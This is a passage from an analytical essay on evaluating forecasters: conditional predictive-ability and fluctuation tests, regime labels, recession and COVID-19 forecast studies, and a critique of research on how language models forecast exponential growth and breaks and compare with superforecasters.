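The groups must depend only on what people knew when the forecaster made the forecast. Let $G$ be 1 if a question belongs to the group and 0 if it does not, and let $\mathcal{F}$ stand for everything known at the time. If $\mathcal{F}$ settles the value of $G$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G\,S(F,Y)\mid\mathcal{F}\big]=G\;\mathbb{E}\big[S(F,Y)\mid\mathcal{F}\big]$$

and the honest report still gets the best expected score, because $G$ is a constant that the forecaster can't do anything about. If $G$ depends on the outcome, it can't come outside the expectation. It is then a weight on the outcome, and the forecaster's dilemma returns.

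The label should also be the same for every forecaster. If each forecaster's own predictions decide which questions go into the group, two forecasters will have different questions in it, and their scores won't be comparable. Grouping by a forecaster's own predictions is fine for checking that one forecaster's calibration, such as by collecting all their forecasts of 20 percent.

### Testing for conditional differences

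The gaps in the table might be luck. The usual test of two forecasters, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the average difference in their scores by its standard error. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, replaced this with a test of whether anything known today helps predict which forecaster will do better next time. If $\Delta L_{t+1}$ is the first forecaster's loss minus the second's, their null hypothesis is

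$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta L_{t+1}\mid\mathcal{F}_t\big]=0$$

No test can check every piece of information in $\mathcal{F}_t$, so the evaluator picks a short list of $q$ signals, $h_t$. Here the list has two entries, one equal to 1 when the warning sign is present and the other equal to 1 when it is absent. The evaluator multiplies each score difference by the signals to get $Z_{t+1}=h_t\,\Delta L_{t+1}$, averages the results over $n$ forecasts, and computes

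$$T=n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z$$

where $\hat\Omega$ is the average of $Z_{t+1}Z_{t+1}'$. If the null hypothesis is true and $n$ is large, $T$ follows a chi-square distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom. When the signals just divide the questions into groups, $T$ is a sum with one term for each group: the number of questions, times the squared mean difference, divided by the mean squared difference.

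For A and B, the warning-sign group contributes 3.1 and the other group 1.9, so $T$ is 5.0. The 5 percent critical value for two signals is 5.99, so 100 questions are not quite enough. With 200 questions in the same proportions, $T$ is 10.0 and the test rejects. The ordinary test on the same 200 questions, with no grouping, gives 1.7 against a critical value of 3.84 and finds nothing. (The chi-square approximation is rough with so few shifts.)

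After a rejection, Giacomini and White suggest regressing the past score differences on the signals and using today's signals to predict the next difference. In the example, this rule picks B when the sign is present and A when it is absent, the combination with a loss of 60. Giacomini and White compare whole forecasting methods, including how much past data each one uses, because a good model can forecast badly if its parameters are out of date.

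They describe the free choice of signals as both an advantage and a shortcoming. A test that omits the relevant signal may have no power, and adding many irrelevant signals dilutes the relevant one.

*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (2020) shows that the null hypothesis holds only when the outcome equals the simple average of the two forecasts plus unpredictable noise. For A and B, the true probability would have to be exactly 3 percent on every question. That is rarely true, so with enough data and the right signals the test would reject the null hypothesis for almost any pair of forecasts. The sizes of the differences in each group therefore matter more than the rejection itself.

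### Performance that changes over time

When nobody can name a warning sign in advance, the evaluator can still look at how the forecasters' relative performance changed over the years, which averages can conceal. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, examined inflation forecasts by the US Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test for systematic errors found no problem in either set (p-values of about 0.8) because the early and late errors cancelled. The same test in rolling windows found systematic errors in both.

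Giacomini and Rossi, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (2010), built the fluctuation test for comparing two forecasters in this way. It has four steps:

1. Compute the difference in loss, $d_j$, for each period.
2. Choose a window of $k$ periods, for example 30 percent of the sample.
3. Slide the window along the sample and compute $F_s=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{k}}\sum d_j$ at each position, where the sum covers the periods in the window and $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the long-run variance of the differences.
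4. Take the largest absolute value of $F_s$ and compare it with a critical value.

With a 30 percent window, the 5 percent critical value is 3.01, compared with about 2 for the ordinary test. It is higher because the largest of many statistics will often exceed 2 by chance. A companion test suits a single, lasting reversal. It splits the sample at each possible date, tests whether the two forecasters were equally good in both parts, and takes the largest result.

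Rossi applied the fluctuation test to forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. In the mid-1980s, but not afterwards, a forecast based on the gap between the two countries' interest rates was significantly better than a forecast of no change. The overall mean squared errors, 0.0249 for the interest-rate forecast and 0.0245 for the no-change forecast, are too close to show this difference.

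Neither the Diebold–Mariano test nor the fluctuation test handles brief upheavals well. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, compared the professional survey's estimates of current US growth with a naive forecast of zero growth. From 2000 to 2019, the survey's typical error was 0.37 percentage points, against 1.66 for the naive forecast, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic was −7.27, which is highly significant. They then added the first three quarters of 2020, when the survey tracked the pandemic collapse well and the naive forecast was far off. The survey's relative lead grew, but the Diebold–Mariano statistic shrank to −1.92, and neither test's result was still significant.

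The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose one period has an enormous difference $D$ and the other $T-1$ periods have differences near zero. The mean is $D/T$ and the standard deviation is about $D/\sqrt{T}$, so the test statistic is

$$\sqrt{T}\times\frac{D/T}{D/\sqrt{T}}=1$$

however large $D$ is. A forecaster who wins hugely on a single shift can never reach significance this way.

Iacone and colleagues ran simulations of 80 periods in which one forecaster's data became noisier. When they quadrupled the variance of the noise for the last 20 periods, the fluctuation test detected the change in 88 percent of runs and the ordinary test in 55 percent. When they multiplied the variance by eight in the last period only, the fluctuation test detected the change in 2 percent of runs and the ordinary test in 3 percent. Flagging 5 percent of runs at random, which is the false-alarm rate the tests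 allow, would have detected more. A test that compares the suspect period with the spread of all the others detected this one-period change in 67 percent of runs.

They recommend leaving short, violent episodes out of the pooled comparison. This makes sense for that comparison, but anyone who cares mainly about shifts should then report the excluded episodes separately. A significant result for one episode shows that performance was unusual in that episode, but another forecaster may do better in the next shift.

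### Economists and recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, collected forecasts of yearly growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or 12 percent. In April of the preceding year, the average private-sector forecast was for falling output in only 5 of those 153 cases. This is the study's best-known result, and it groups by outcome. Its counts also allow the opposite grouping, by what the forecasters predicted:

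| Forecast date | Recessions predicted (of 153) | False alarms | Predicted recessions that happened | Recessions when forecasters predicted growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 11.4% |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 10.9% |
| April, same year | 84 | 27 | 76% | 5.8% |
| October, same year | 118 | 33 | 78% | 3.0% |

The last two columns show what a user could have acted on. Forecasts made in April of the year before rarely predicted recession, but those that did were worth taking seriously, because the risk of recession was then roughly three times as high as usual. A prediction of growth gave a user almost no information, since the risk of recession was 11.4 percent after one and 11.7 percent overall.

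Grouping years by outcome overstates the failure in two ways. First, growth in recession years was on average 5.85 percentage points below the April forecast, but even an ideal forecaster would look too optimistic in years selected for bad growth. Second, the forecasts are single numbers, and someone who sees a 30 percent chance of recession will usually still give a positive central forecast. So, roughly, the study counts a recession as predicted only if forecasters thought it more likely than not. We can't tell from these data whether the economists failed a user who would act on a 10 percent chance of recession.

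A part of the study that uses all the years gives better evidence of a real fault. If forecasters took in news fully as it arrived, one revision would not predict the next. An and colleagues found that when forecasters cut a growth forecast by one point between October and April, they cut it by another 0.35 points on average by the following October, so they were reacting too slowly. The first revision was public before the second was made, which means that this test doesn't select by outcome and that anyone could have corrected for the slowness.

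### COVID-19 cases

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from research teams during the pandemic, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a combined forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, predicting case numbers one to four weeks ahead. The paper used the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS from a few quantiles, and compared each model with a baseline that predicts no change and bases its uncertainty on past changes.

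They also labelled each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir. Most models did better in peaks and nadirs than the baseline's average over all phases, and worse than that average when cases were rising or falling. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the share of outcomes inside the 95 percent intervals fell below 50 percent. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

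The labels describe the week that the teams were trying to predict, and they depend on later data. A week counts as a peak, for instance, if it falls between an increasing phase and a decreasing one, which nobody can know until cases have started to fall. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the phase is unknown in real time. They also found that teams generally predicted too few cases in increasing phases and too many in decreasing ones, but labeling weeks in hindsight can produce this pattern even when forecasters make no mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 cases this week and a forecaster correctly sees even odds of 1,200 and 800 next week. The central forecast of 1,000 will be too low if the week turns out to be increasing and too high if it turns out to be decreasing.

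Selection can't explain the intervals' poor coverage, though. If a model's 95 percent intervals are calibrated overall, only 5 percent of outcomes fall outside them, so a group with coverage below 50 percent can contain at most a tenth of the forecasts. Coverage was also poor without any grouping. Only one model covered at least 90 percent of outcomes at every geographical scale, and the worst covered 23 percent. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports the same overconfidence for people and models, whose 90 percent intervals contained 62 to 69 percent of case counts. So the forecasters were overconfident, but it is less certain how much of the problem was specific to growth phases.

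LNQ-ens1, the only model with good coverage, also beat the baseline in all four phases. But it stopped submitting in June 2021, before Delta and Omicron, so its score for increasing phases doesn't include the two waves that the other models forecast poorly. Comparing models fairly within a regime requires scoring them on the same episodes.

This study would be more useful to a health department if it grouped forecasts by the growth rate estimated on the day of each forecast. *Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* gives some reason to think this would help, because it found that different models did best as cases rose, peaked, declined and tailed off in the 2022–23 mpox outbreak. A department could use this finding only if it could recognise the phase in time.

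### How many shifts an evaluation needs

Splitting forecasts by regime leaves fewer in each group, and shifts are scarce to begin with. We can work out how many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart. If the true rate of shifts is $b$, a forecaster who says $b$ gains on average

$$b\ln\frac{b}{a}+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

per question over one who says $a$. The unit is the nat, the unit of a logarithmic score with natural logarithms. For 5 percent against 1 percent this is 0.041 nats, the same gap as in the earlier comparison of A and B. A likelihood ratio of 20 corresponds to $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats, so on average it takes about 73 independent questions to get there. If the true rate is 0.5 percent and the other forecaster says 0.1 percent, it takes about 740.

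In both cases the questions will contain about 3.7 shifts on average. So when a forecaster's estimates are too low by a factor of five, the evaluation depends mainly on the number of shifts, and the quiet questions mostly add waiting time.

The average also understates how many questions an evaluator needs. With 73 questions and a true rate of 5 percent, the likelihood ratio reaches 20 only if at least four shifts happen, and the probability of that is about one half. There is an 11 percent chance of one shift or none, and the evidence then favours the wrong forecaster. With no shifts, it does so by 20 to 1. To have a 90 percent chance of reaching a ratio of 20 in favour of the right forecaster, an evaluator needs roughly 250 questions.

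### Many questions about one event

These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI often aren't. Suppose a tournament has questions on ten benchmarks, and one model release makes scores jump on all of them. B gave each jump five times the probability that A did. Multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent gives $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million to one in B's favour, but if the benchmarks always jump together, the correct ratio is 5 to one.

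Partial correlation does partial damage. If each release settles $m$ questions, and the outcomes of any two of them have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating an average difference between A and B. With ten releases, ten benchmarks each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 questions are worth 18. Using 100 benchmarks per release instead raises this only to 19.8, and it can never exceed 20, which is the number of releases divided by the correlation. To match 73 independent questions, the tournament would need at least 37 releases, however many benchmarks it used.

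The recession and pandemic studies have the same problem. Of the 153 recessions, 40 happened in 2009, and all five that forecasters predicted in April of the year before they happened came in 2008 or later. The COVID-19 study has millions of forecasts but only a few national waves, and Lopez and colleagues found that the combined forecast's scores were correlated between nearby states. Adding forecasters doesn't help much, because the errors of the private-sector and International Monetary Fund growth forecasts have a correlation above 0.9.

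In *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, Timmermann and Zhu separate errors due to common factors from errors specific to each unit, and show when forecasters can be compared using many units in a single period. One of their approaches takes the common factors as given. Applied to AI, that approach could establish who forecast a particular release better across many benchmarks, but the evaluator would need more releases to establish who will do better on the next one. A simple safeguard is to treat all the questions that one event could settle as a single cluster and report the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

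### Labelling regimes in real time

Official regime labels usually arrive too late for forecasters to use. The committee that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. An evaluator who groups forecasts by the committee's dates is using information that the forecasters didn't have. Rossi notes that data revisions cause a less obvious version of this problem. The figure for GDP in December 2000 could differ in a dataset from a year later, so a label such as "growth below 1 percent" should use the figures available on the day of the forecast.

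Rolling windows need the same care. *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) compares forecasts over windows that look only backwards, so that later data don't contaminate the measure. It also offers a test for monitoring two forecasters as new results arrive. The test's critical value rises over time to allow for the repeated checking. At the 5 percent level, it goes from 2.80 at the start to 2.92 once the record has doubled in length.

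A bigger worry is that the evaluator can choose how to define a regime. Unstable conditions for AI forecasts might mean the three months after a major release, a period of unusually fast growth in computing power, or any time when forecasters disagree widely. All of these are legitimate because people could know them in advance. But an evaluator who tries 20 unrelated labels on two equally good forecasters has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5 percent level. The evaluator also chooses the width of the window, and Krueger's software for the fluctuation test accepts anything from 10 to 90 percent of the sample. The remedy, as with tail weights, is to publish the labelling rule and its data source before the forecasts come in. If the evaluator wants to explore many labels, Giacomini and White suggest methods that control the rate of false discoveries.

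Some shifts come with no sign that anyone could have used as a label. Their questions end up in the calm group, as one of the five did in the example at the start of this section, and there they are once again a few bad misses among many easy successes. Grouping by regime therefore works best alongside the other scores:

| Approach | Detects | Misses | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper score averaged over all questions | Better overall forecasts, given the weights built into the score | Failures on rare shifts that add little to the average | Outcomes for every question, including quiet ones |
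| Tail-weighted score | Better forecasts of large outcomes or for users with low action thresholds | Which conditions cause the failures; some properties of the extreme tail | A cutoff or weights fixed in advance; forecasts that describe the tail |
| Regime-conditional score | Forecasters whose relative accuracy depends on known conditions | Shifts without an advance sign; differences hidden by small groups | Labels fixed in advance from information available at the time; several independent shifts |

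## AI systems as forecasters when two scores disagree

Merrill and colleagues report that more capable language models make better forecasts under the Brier score but worse long-range forecasts under the CRPS. The two scores rank the models differently even when applied to the same set of forecasts. Because the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold, the difference must come from particular thresholds, and finding them helps to decide which score to rely on.

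### Forecasting a strategy game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) runs its main experiment in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and go to war. Simple programs play against each other for 60 turns. A language model then gets a report of about 300 lines covering every civilisation's history and current state, along with questions about seven later dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. The programs then play on, and the results settle the questions. No model can have seen the outcomes in training, and evaluators can generate as many collapses as they like instead of waiting for real ones.

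Some questions are yes-or-no, such as whether a treasury will exceed a certain sum. Others require a forecast of the sum itself, expressed as five quantiles. The benchmark also includes questions about turn 60 to check that the models can read the reports. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely made almost no mistakes on these questions.

Merrill and colleagues compared forecasting scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rating that combines results from many standard benchmarks. Their panel of 28 models from seven developers ranges from GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated 114, to Claude Opus 4.6, rated 155. They used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. It is +1 if a more capable model always forecasts better, −1 if it always forecasts worse, and near 0 if capability makes no difference.

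| Questions | Score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| All six quantities, 30 turns ahead | CRPS | +0.67 |
| All six quantities, 210 turns ahead | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Four quantities that often fall | Brier | +0.50 |
| The same four, same forecasts | CRPS | −0.51 |

The last two rows rule out any difference between the questions as the cause of the disagreement. For treasury, territory, population and number of cities, the researchers used each set of quantiles to calculate the probability that the outcome would exceed the median outcome. The more capable models had better Brier scores for that probability but worse CRPS for the same quantiles.

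At the longest range, the CRPS correlation was negative for all four of these quantities. It was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for a civilisation's overall score, which rarely falls for long. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. Treasuries are unstable in this game, dropping more than 40 percent from their peak in 91 percent of cases. Without them, the correlation for the other three quantities shrinks to −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

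The result doesn't depend on one company's models. The correlation was −0.80 among ten OpenAI models, and keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families moved the overall figure from −0.42 to −0.68. The small number of games is a bigger worry. Merrill and colleagues mention 55 worlds, but Lee and colleagues list 11. The sample reports cover five civilisations each, so the 55 are probably civilisations in 11 games. Civilisations in the same game fight each other, so their outcomes are far from independent. The published 95 percent interval for the −0.42, from −0.72 to −0.02, accounts for variation in the choice of models but not in the choice of games.

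Long-range forecasts were also poor under both scores. At 210 turns, the nine models averaged a Brier score of 0.264, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to every question. Their average CRPS was 64 percent of the range that the benchmark sets for each quantity. Spreading the probability evenly over that range would score at most 33 percent for any outcome inside it. The correlations at this distance therefore mostly compare forecasters who, on average, did worse than someone with no information could have done.

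### Fast growth and sudden breaks

Merrill and colleagues attribute the reversal to how more capable models handle accelerating growth. These models are better at spotting it and extend it further, which raises the upper quantiles of their forecasts but leaves the lower ones where they are. This helps while growth continues, but when growth breaks, the 90th percentile ends up far above the outcome. The pinball loss for individual quantiles is consistent with this explanation. From the shortest range to the longest, the correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.78 to −0.57 for the 90th percentile and hardly changed for the 10th.

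Lee and colleagues also report that by the last two dates, roughly half of all treasury outcomes fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile, compared with the 10 percent expected from a calibrated forecaster. For anyone guarding against a collapse, missing the collapses is a worse failure than an inflated 90th percentile. Greater capability did not cause this failure or fix it.

To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model in which infections grow exponentially until an intervention reduces transmission. Language models received the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62. In a control experiment where the numbers rose in a straight line before dropping, it was +0.61. The researchers concluded that the effect requires both fast growth and a break.

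The paper describes this control inconsistently. The main text gives a correlation of +0.61, one appendix reports a null correlation at every horizon, and another gives +0.52, with +0.70 for a version in which the drop is permanent. The more capable models don't do worse in any of these accounts, so a drop alone doesn't seem to be enough to make them do worse.

It is less clear whether the break is necessary, because nobody tested fast growth without one. Merrill and colleagues expected no effect in that case and left the test out. But exponential forecasts can go badly wrong without a break. If a series grows by 10 percent a day and a model projects 12 percent, the forecast is 44 times too high after 210 days. The simulated breaks are also less abrupt than they sound. With middle values of the published parameters (a population of 500,000, and each case infecting 2.75 others at first), new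 infections peak on about day 67, before the earliest intervention on day 70, because so many people are already immune. In many of these epidemics, the turn was probably part of the original process rather than a regime shift.

The effect also appeared in real data:

| Data | Series | Correlation under CRPS | Change when the prompt identifies the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | 50 | −0.62 | +0.24 |
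| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 1,339 | −0.41 | +0.36 |
| COVID-19 cases by country | 60 | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| US house prices from 2006 | 19 | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Hyperinflation | 12 | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| Influenza in US regions | 50 | +0.14 | not tested |

The researchers included influenza to check whether disease data in general caused the effect, in which case it should have appeared for flu too. Before testing either disease, they had specified fast growth and a possible break as the trigger, and flu seasons rise much less steeply than measles epidemics. The flu result of +0.14 is compatible with no relationship. A second test, on flu epidemics between 1919 and 1951, gave +0.22 but used only seven models, too few to add much evidence.

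In every experiment except the game, most of the models capable of extended reasoning ran at their lowest reasoning setting. This seems to matter little for long-range forecasts. When three of the most capable models repeated part of the measles test with extended reasoning, their scores at 16 and 20 weeks barely changed.

### Which thresholds cause the reversal

The measles data show the disagreement most clearly. The researchers used every pre-vaccine season with adequate records, whether or not it was severe. At 16 weeks, the correlation between model capability and performance on CRPS was −0.40, so more capable models tended to do worse. The researchers also published Brier scores at nine thresholds, set at every tenth percentile of measles outcomes from the 10th to the 90th. More capable models tended to have better Brier scores at all nine, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55.

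Merrill and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal comes from adding up thresholds, not from which threshold an evaluator picks. But a model that beats another at every threshold must also beat it on the sum. Rank correlations across 28 models don't follow this rule exactly, but some thresholds must strongly favour the less capable models, and they almost certainly lie outside the range tested. There is little room below the 10th percentile because case counts can't fall below zero, but there is no limit above the 90th.

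The forecasts were also poorly calibrated. Averaged over the panel, only 21 percent of outcomes at 16 weeks fell below the forecast 90th percentile and only 10 percent fell below the forecast median, so most forecasts were much too low. More capable models tended to be better calibrated here, though, with more outcomes below their 90th percentiles (a correlation of +0.54).

This is hard to reconcile with part of the paper's explanation, which points to ordinary seasons in which a raised 90th percentile lay well above a modest outcome. For the average model, that can have happened in at most 21 percent of cases. The pinball loss at the 90th percentile adds 0.9 for each unit the forecast falls below the outcome and 0.1 for each unit it lies above. For overshoots in 21 percent of cases to add more loss than shortfalls in the other 79 percent, they have to be about 34 times as large on average.

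Some of them were far larger than that. Mistral's three models averaged a CRPS of about 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast each averaged more than 100,000. With 1,339 series, a single forecast with a CRPS of 134 million is enough to push a model's average above 100,000. A rank correlation doesn't depend on how far apart the models' averages are, but one absurd forecast can still move a model from the top of the ranking to the bottom. DeepSeek-V3 is in the lower half of the panel by capability, so the most capable models were not the only ones to make these blunders.

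An invented example shows how the two scores can disagree. A state reports 1,000 cases. One model had given a narrow forecast, with its probability spread evenly between 100 and 500. Another had given a wide forecast, with 80 percent spread evenly between 200 and 1,800 and the other 20 percent spread evenly between 1,800 and 2 million, which puts its 90th percentile at about a million.

| | CRPS from thresholds up to 1,800 | CRPS from thresholds above 1,800 | Total |
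|---|---|---|---|
| Timid model | 633 | 0 | 633 |
| Bold model | 181 | 26,600 | 26,800 |

The bold model is much better over the range in which outcomes normally fall but loses by a factor of 42 overall. That penalty would be fair if a computer ordered supplies automatically from the forecast's 90th percentile, because the state would buy enough for a million patients. An epidemiologist, however, would see at once that the number was impossible and ignore it. The raw CRPS therefore suits forecasts that nobody checks. For forecasts that someone does check, an evaluator could set an upper limit in advance, such as the state's population, and count only thresholds below it.

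The paper recommends that evaluators use the CRPS, the logarithmic score or Brier scores at a range of upper-tail thresholds. On the paper's measles data, the Brier scores would not have shown the problem unless the thresholds went beyond the 90th percentile of outcomes.

### The Llama comparison

Capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, so Merrill and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison within one family. They took Llama 3.1 in two sizes, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each size comes as a base model, which only continues text, and as an assistant, which has had further training to follow instructions. All four continued the same 100 simulated epidemics ten times each. Because this method uses no quantiles, the straight lines that join the quantiles in the other experiments can't be responsible for the result. The CRPS at 210 days was:

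| Model | Median series | Average without the most extreme series |
|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70B assistant | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405B assistant | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Greater size and further training each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them much worse than either alone. In the smaller model, the extra training hardly changed the error on a typical series but multiplied it by ten or more in 41 percent of series. In the larger model, that share was 63 percent, and the error on a typical series rose as well. On 100 series that grew in a straight line, all four models did about equally well. Unlike the earlier control, this one had no drop, so it can't separate the effect of fast growth from that of a break.

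No simulated population exceeded a million people, so an error of 10¹⁶ means the model predicted far more infections than there were people. The models received only numbers, from which this limit could not be determined. The experiment also can't show which part of the extra training is responsible, because Meta combines several training steps and doesn't release the intermediate models.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

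Epidemiologists have a way to keep a few enormous errors from dominating a score. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse et al., 2023) proposes taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS, after adding a small constant if counts can be zero. A forecast of double the actual count then receives about the same penalty whether that count is 100 or 100,000. For a process that grows exponentially, this comes close to scoring the predicted growth rate.

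The transformed score is a threshold-weighted CRPS in another form. Since a small step in $\ln x$ equals $dx/x$,

$$\text{CRPS}_{\log}(F,y)=\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{x}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

The weight $1/x$ is fixed in advance and never negative, so the score is still proper. A threshold of a million cases gets a thousandth of the weight of a threshold of a thousand. In the example above, the bold model now scores 0.39 and the timid one 1.04, so the ranking reverses.

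Merrill and colleagues didn't score their forecasts this way. In the Llama comparison they repeated a test on the logarithm of the CRPS, but that is a different calculation, which still starts from errors in raw numbers. For measles the sign could well change, because the more capable models were ahead at every threshold tested and the new weighting reduces the influence of the region where they must have lost. House prices, however, change by a modest percentage over three years, and over such a range a logarithmic scale is almost the same as an ordinary one, so the −0.67 would very probably remain.

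Hyperinflation is harder to forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, given Brazilian price data for 1985 to 1989, noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it followed the trend to a median about seven million times too high. On a logarithmic scale that error is 15.8, about the same as the total for 14 forecasts that are each off by a factor of three. The forecast still scores very badly, but it no longer determines the average by itself. The Llama result would probably hold on this scale too, since the larger assistant did much worse even on the typical series.

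The paper shows that some capable models occasionally make gigantic errors when they extrapolate unlabelled exponential data, and that a Brier score at an ordinary threshold doesn't detect them. The broader claim, that capability makes forecasts of such series worse, depends partly on the scale used for scoring. Rescoring the published forecasts on a log scale would take little effort and settle much of the question.

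### Telling the model what it is forecasting

Most people asking for an epidemic forecast would mention the epidemic. When the prompt named the country and the starting date, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models became the better forecasters. The house-price correlation also changed sign. A vaguer hint that the trend might or might not continue helped somewhat with house prices but made little difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

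Memory could explain much of this improvement. A model that reads "COVID-19 cases in Italy" may recall what happened there, because its training data include later accounts of the pandemic. This problem is common when testing language models on past events, and telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably solve it. Search tools make the problem worse by returning pages written or edited after the event.

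The measles experiment largely avoids the problem. One version added a sentence saying only that the numbers described a communicable disease in a population. Among the 23 models with enough usable answers, the 20-week correlation moved from −0.50 to −0.08. The sentence didn't reveal the outcome, so the models seem to have used general knowledge about epidemics. At 12 weeks, though, the correlation moved only from −0.49 to −0.39.

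None of the prompts corrected the forecasts for hyperinflation. In a separate test, four models explained what was happening in each country's economy and identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Recognizing hyperinflation evidently did not lead them to forecast its end. Many hyperinflations stop suddenly when a government replaces the currency, and few people can predict the month.

### Series chosen because they broke

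Merrill and colleagues picked the COVID-19, house-price and hyperinflation series because growth had ended in them, and acknowledge that series chosen this way can't show how often models fail in practice. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, since a forecaster who always predicts collapse will score well on a sample of collapsed booms. The 19 housing markets also fell in the same national crash, so they are closer to one observation than to 19. The game and the measles seasons deserve more weight because they don't have this fault.

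Comparisons of AI weather models can be biased when they score only record-breaking days. In the study by Biegert and colleagues, scoring only the heat records that occurred counted the records that the AI model Aurora missed but left out most of the false alarms from the physics-based model HRES, which biased the comparison in favour of HRES.

Even Aurora's shortfall doesn't prove that the model is faulty, because a forecast of the average outcome varies less than the outcomes themselves and so crosses a record threshold less often, however good it is. Aurora's forecasts are less extreme because it was trained to minimise average error. The language models had no such training on epidemics or prices, and their worst errors were in the opposite direction.

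The same kind of selection affects a test of whether AI can foresee scientific progress. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and asked six models to date them. All six models' dates were too late on average, GPT-5.4's by 9.5 months. Some of this apparent pessimism comes from the choice of events, because every advance on the list had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data end in August 2025, so its dates for later advances could be years too late but at most about seven months too early.

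Wu and colleagues also ran a less vulnerable test. They asked the models whether a described advance would happen by a given date, and mixed in altered descriptions of things that did not happen. The models were right between 44 and 53 percent of the time, worse than the 57 percent they would have scored by always answering "no". But as with Finley's tornadoes, the percentage of correct answers suits only users with an action threshold of 50 percent. A research funder who wants early warning of an unlikely breakthrough would need the models' probabilities.

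### What the tournaments measure

AI systems have caught up, or nearly caught up, with expert forecasters on the best-known forecasting benchmarks. An earlier post from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026. Parity seems to have come sooner. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the data could not distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind it.

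Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters (bots) on the same questions. In its latest results, from 1 December 2026, the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A point is one hundredth of a unit of logarithmic score, so on average the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.26 percent higher, in relative terms, than the bots did. The gap is far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025 it was 20 points, or about 22 percent. Four individual professionals still beat every bot.

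Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputes the ForecastBench comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the ranking relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute that runs ForecastBench agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally discuss and revise them. It also says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets wrongly concluded that US interest rates would stop rising, and superforecasters did not. Good Judgment chose this example itself, so it is weak evidence without the full record.

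A further objection is that systems can copy market prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the benchmark's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the prices they received. After correction for multiple testing, none beat the price, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity between the best people and the best programs on these questions therefore means roughly that both are about as good as the market. A program that copies the market will also miss any regime shift that the market misses.

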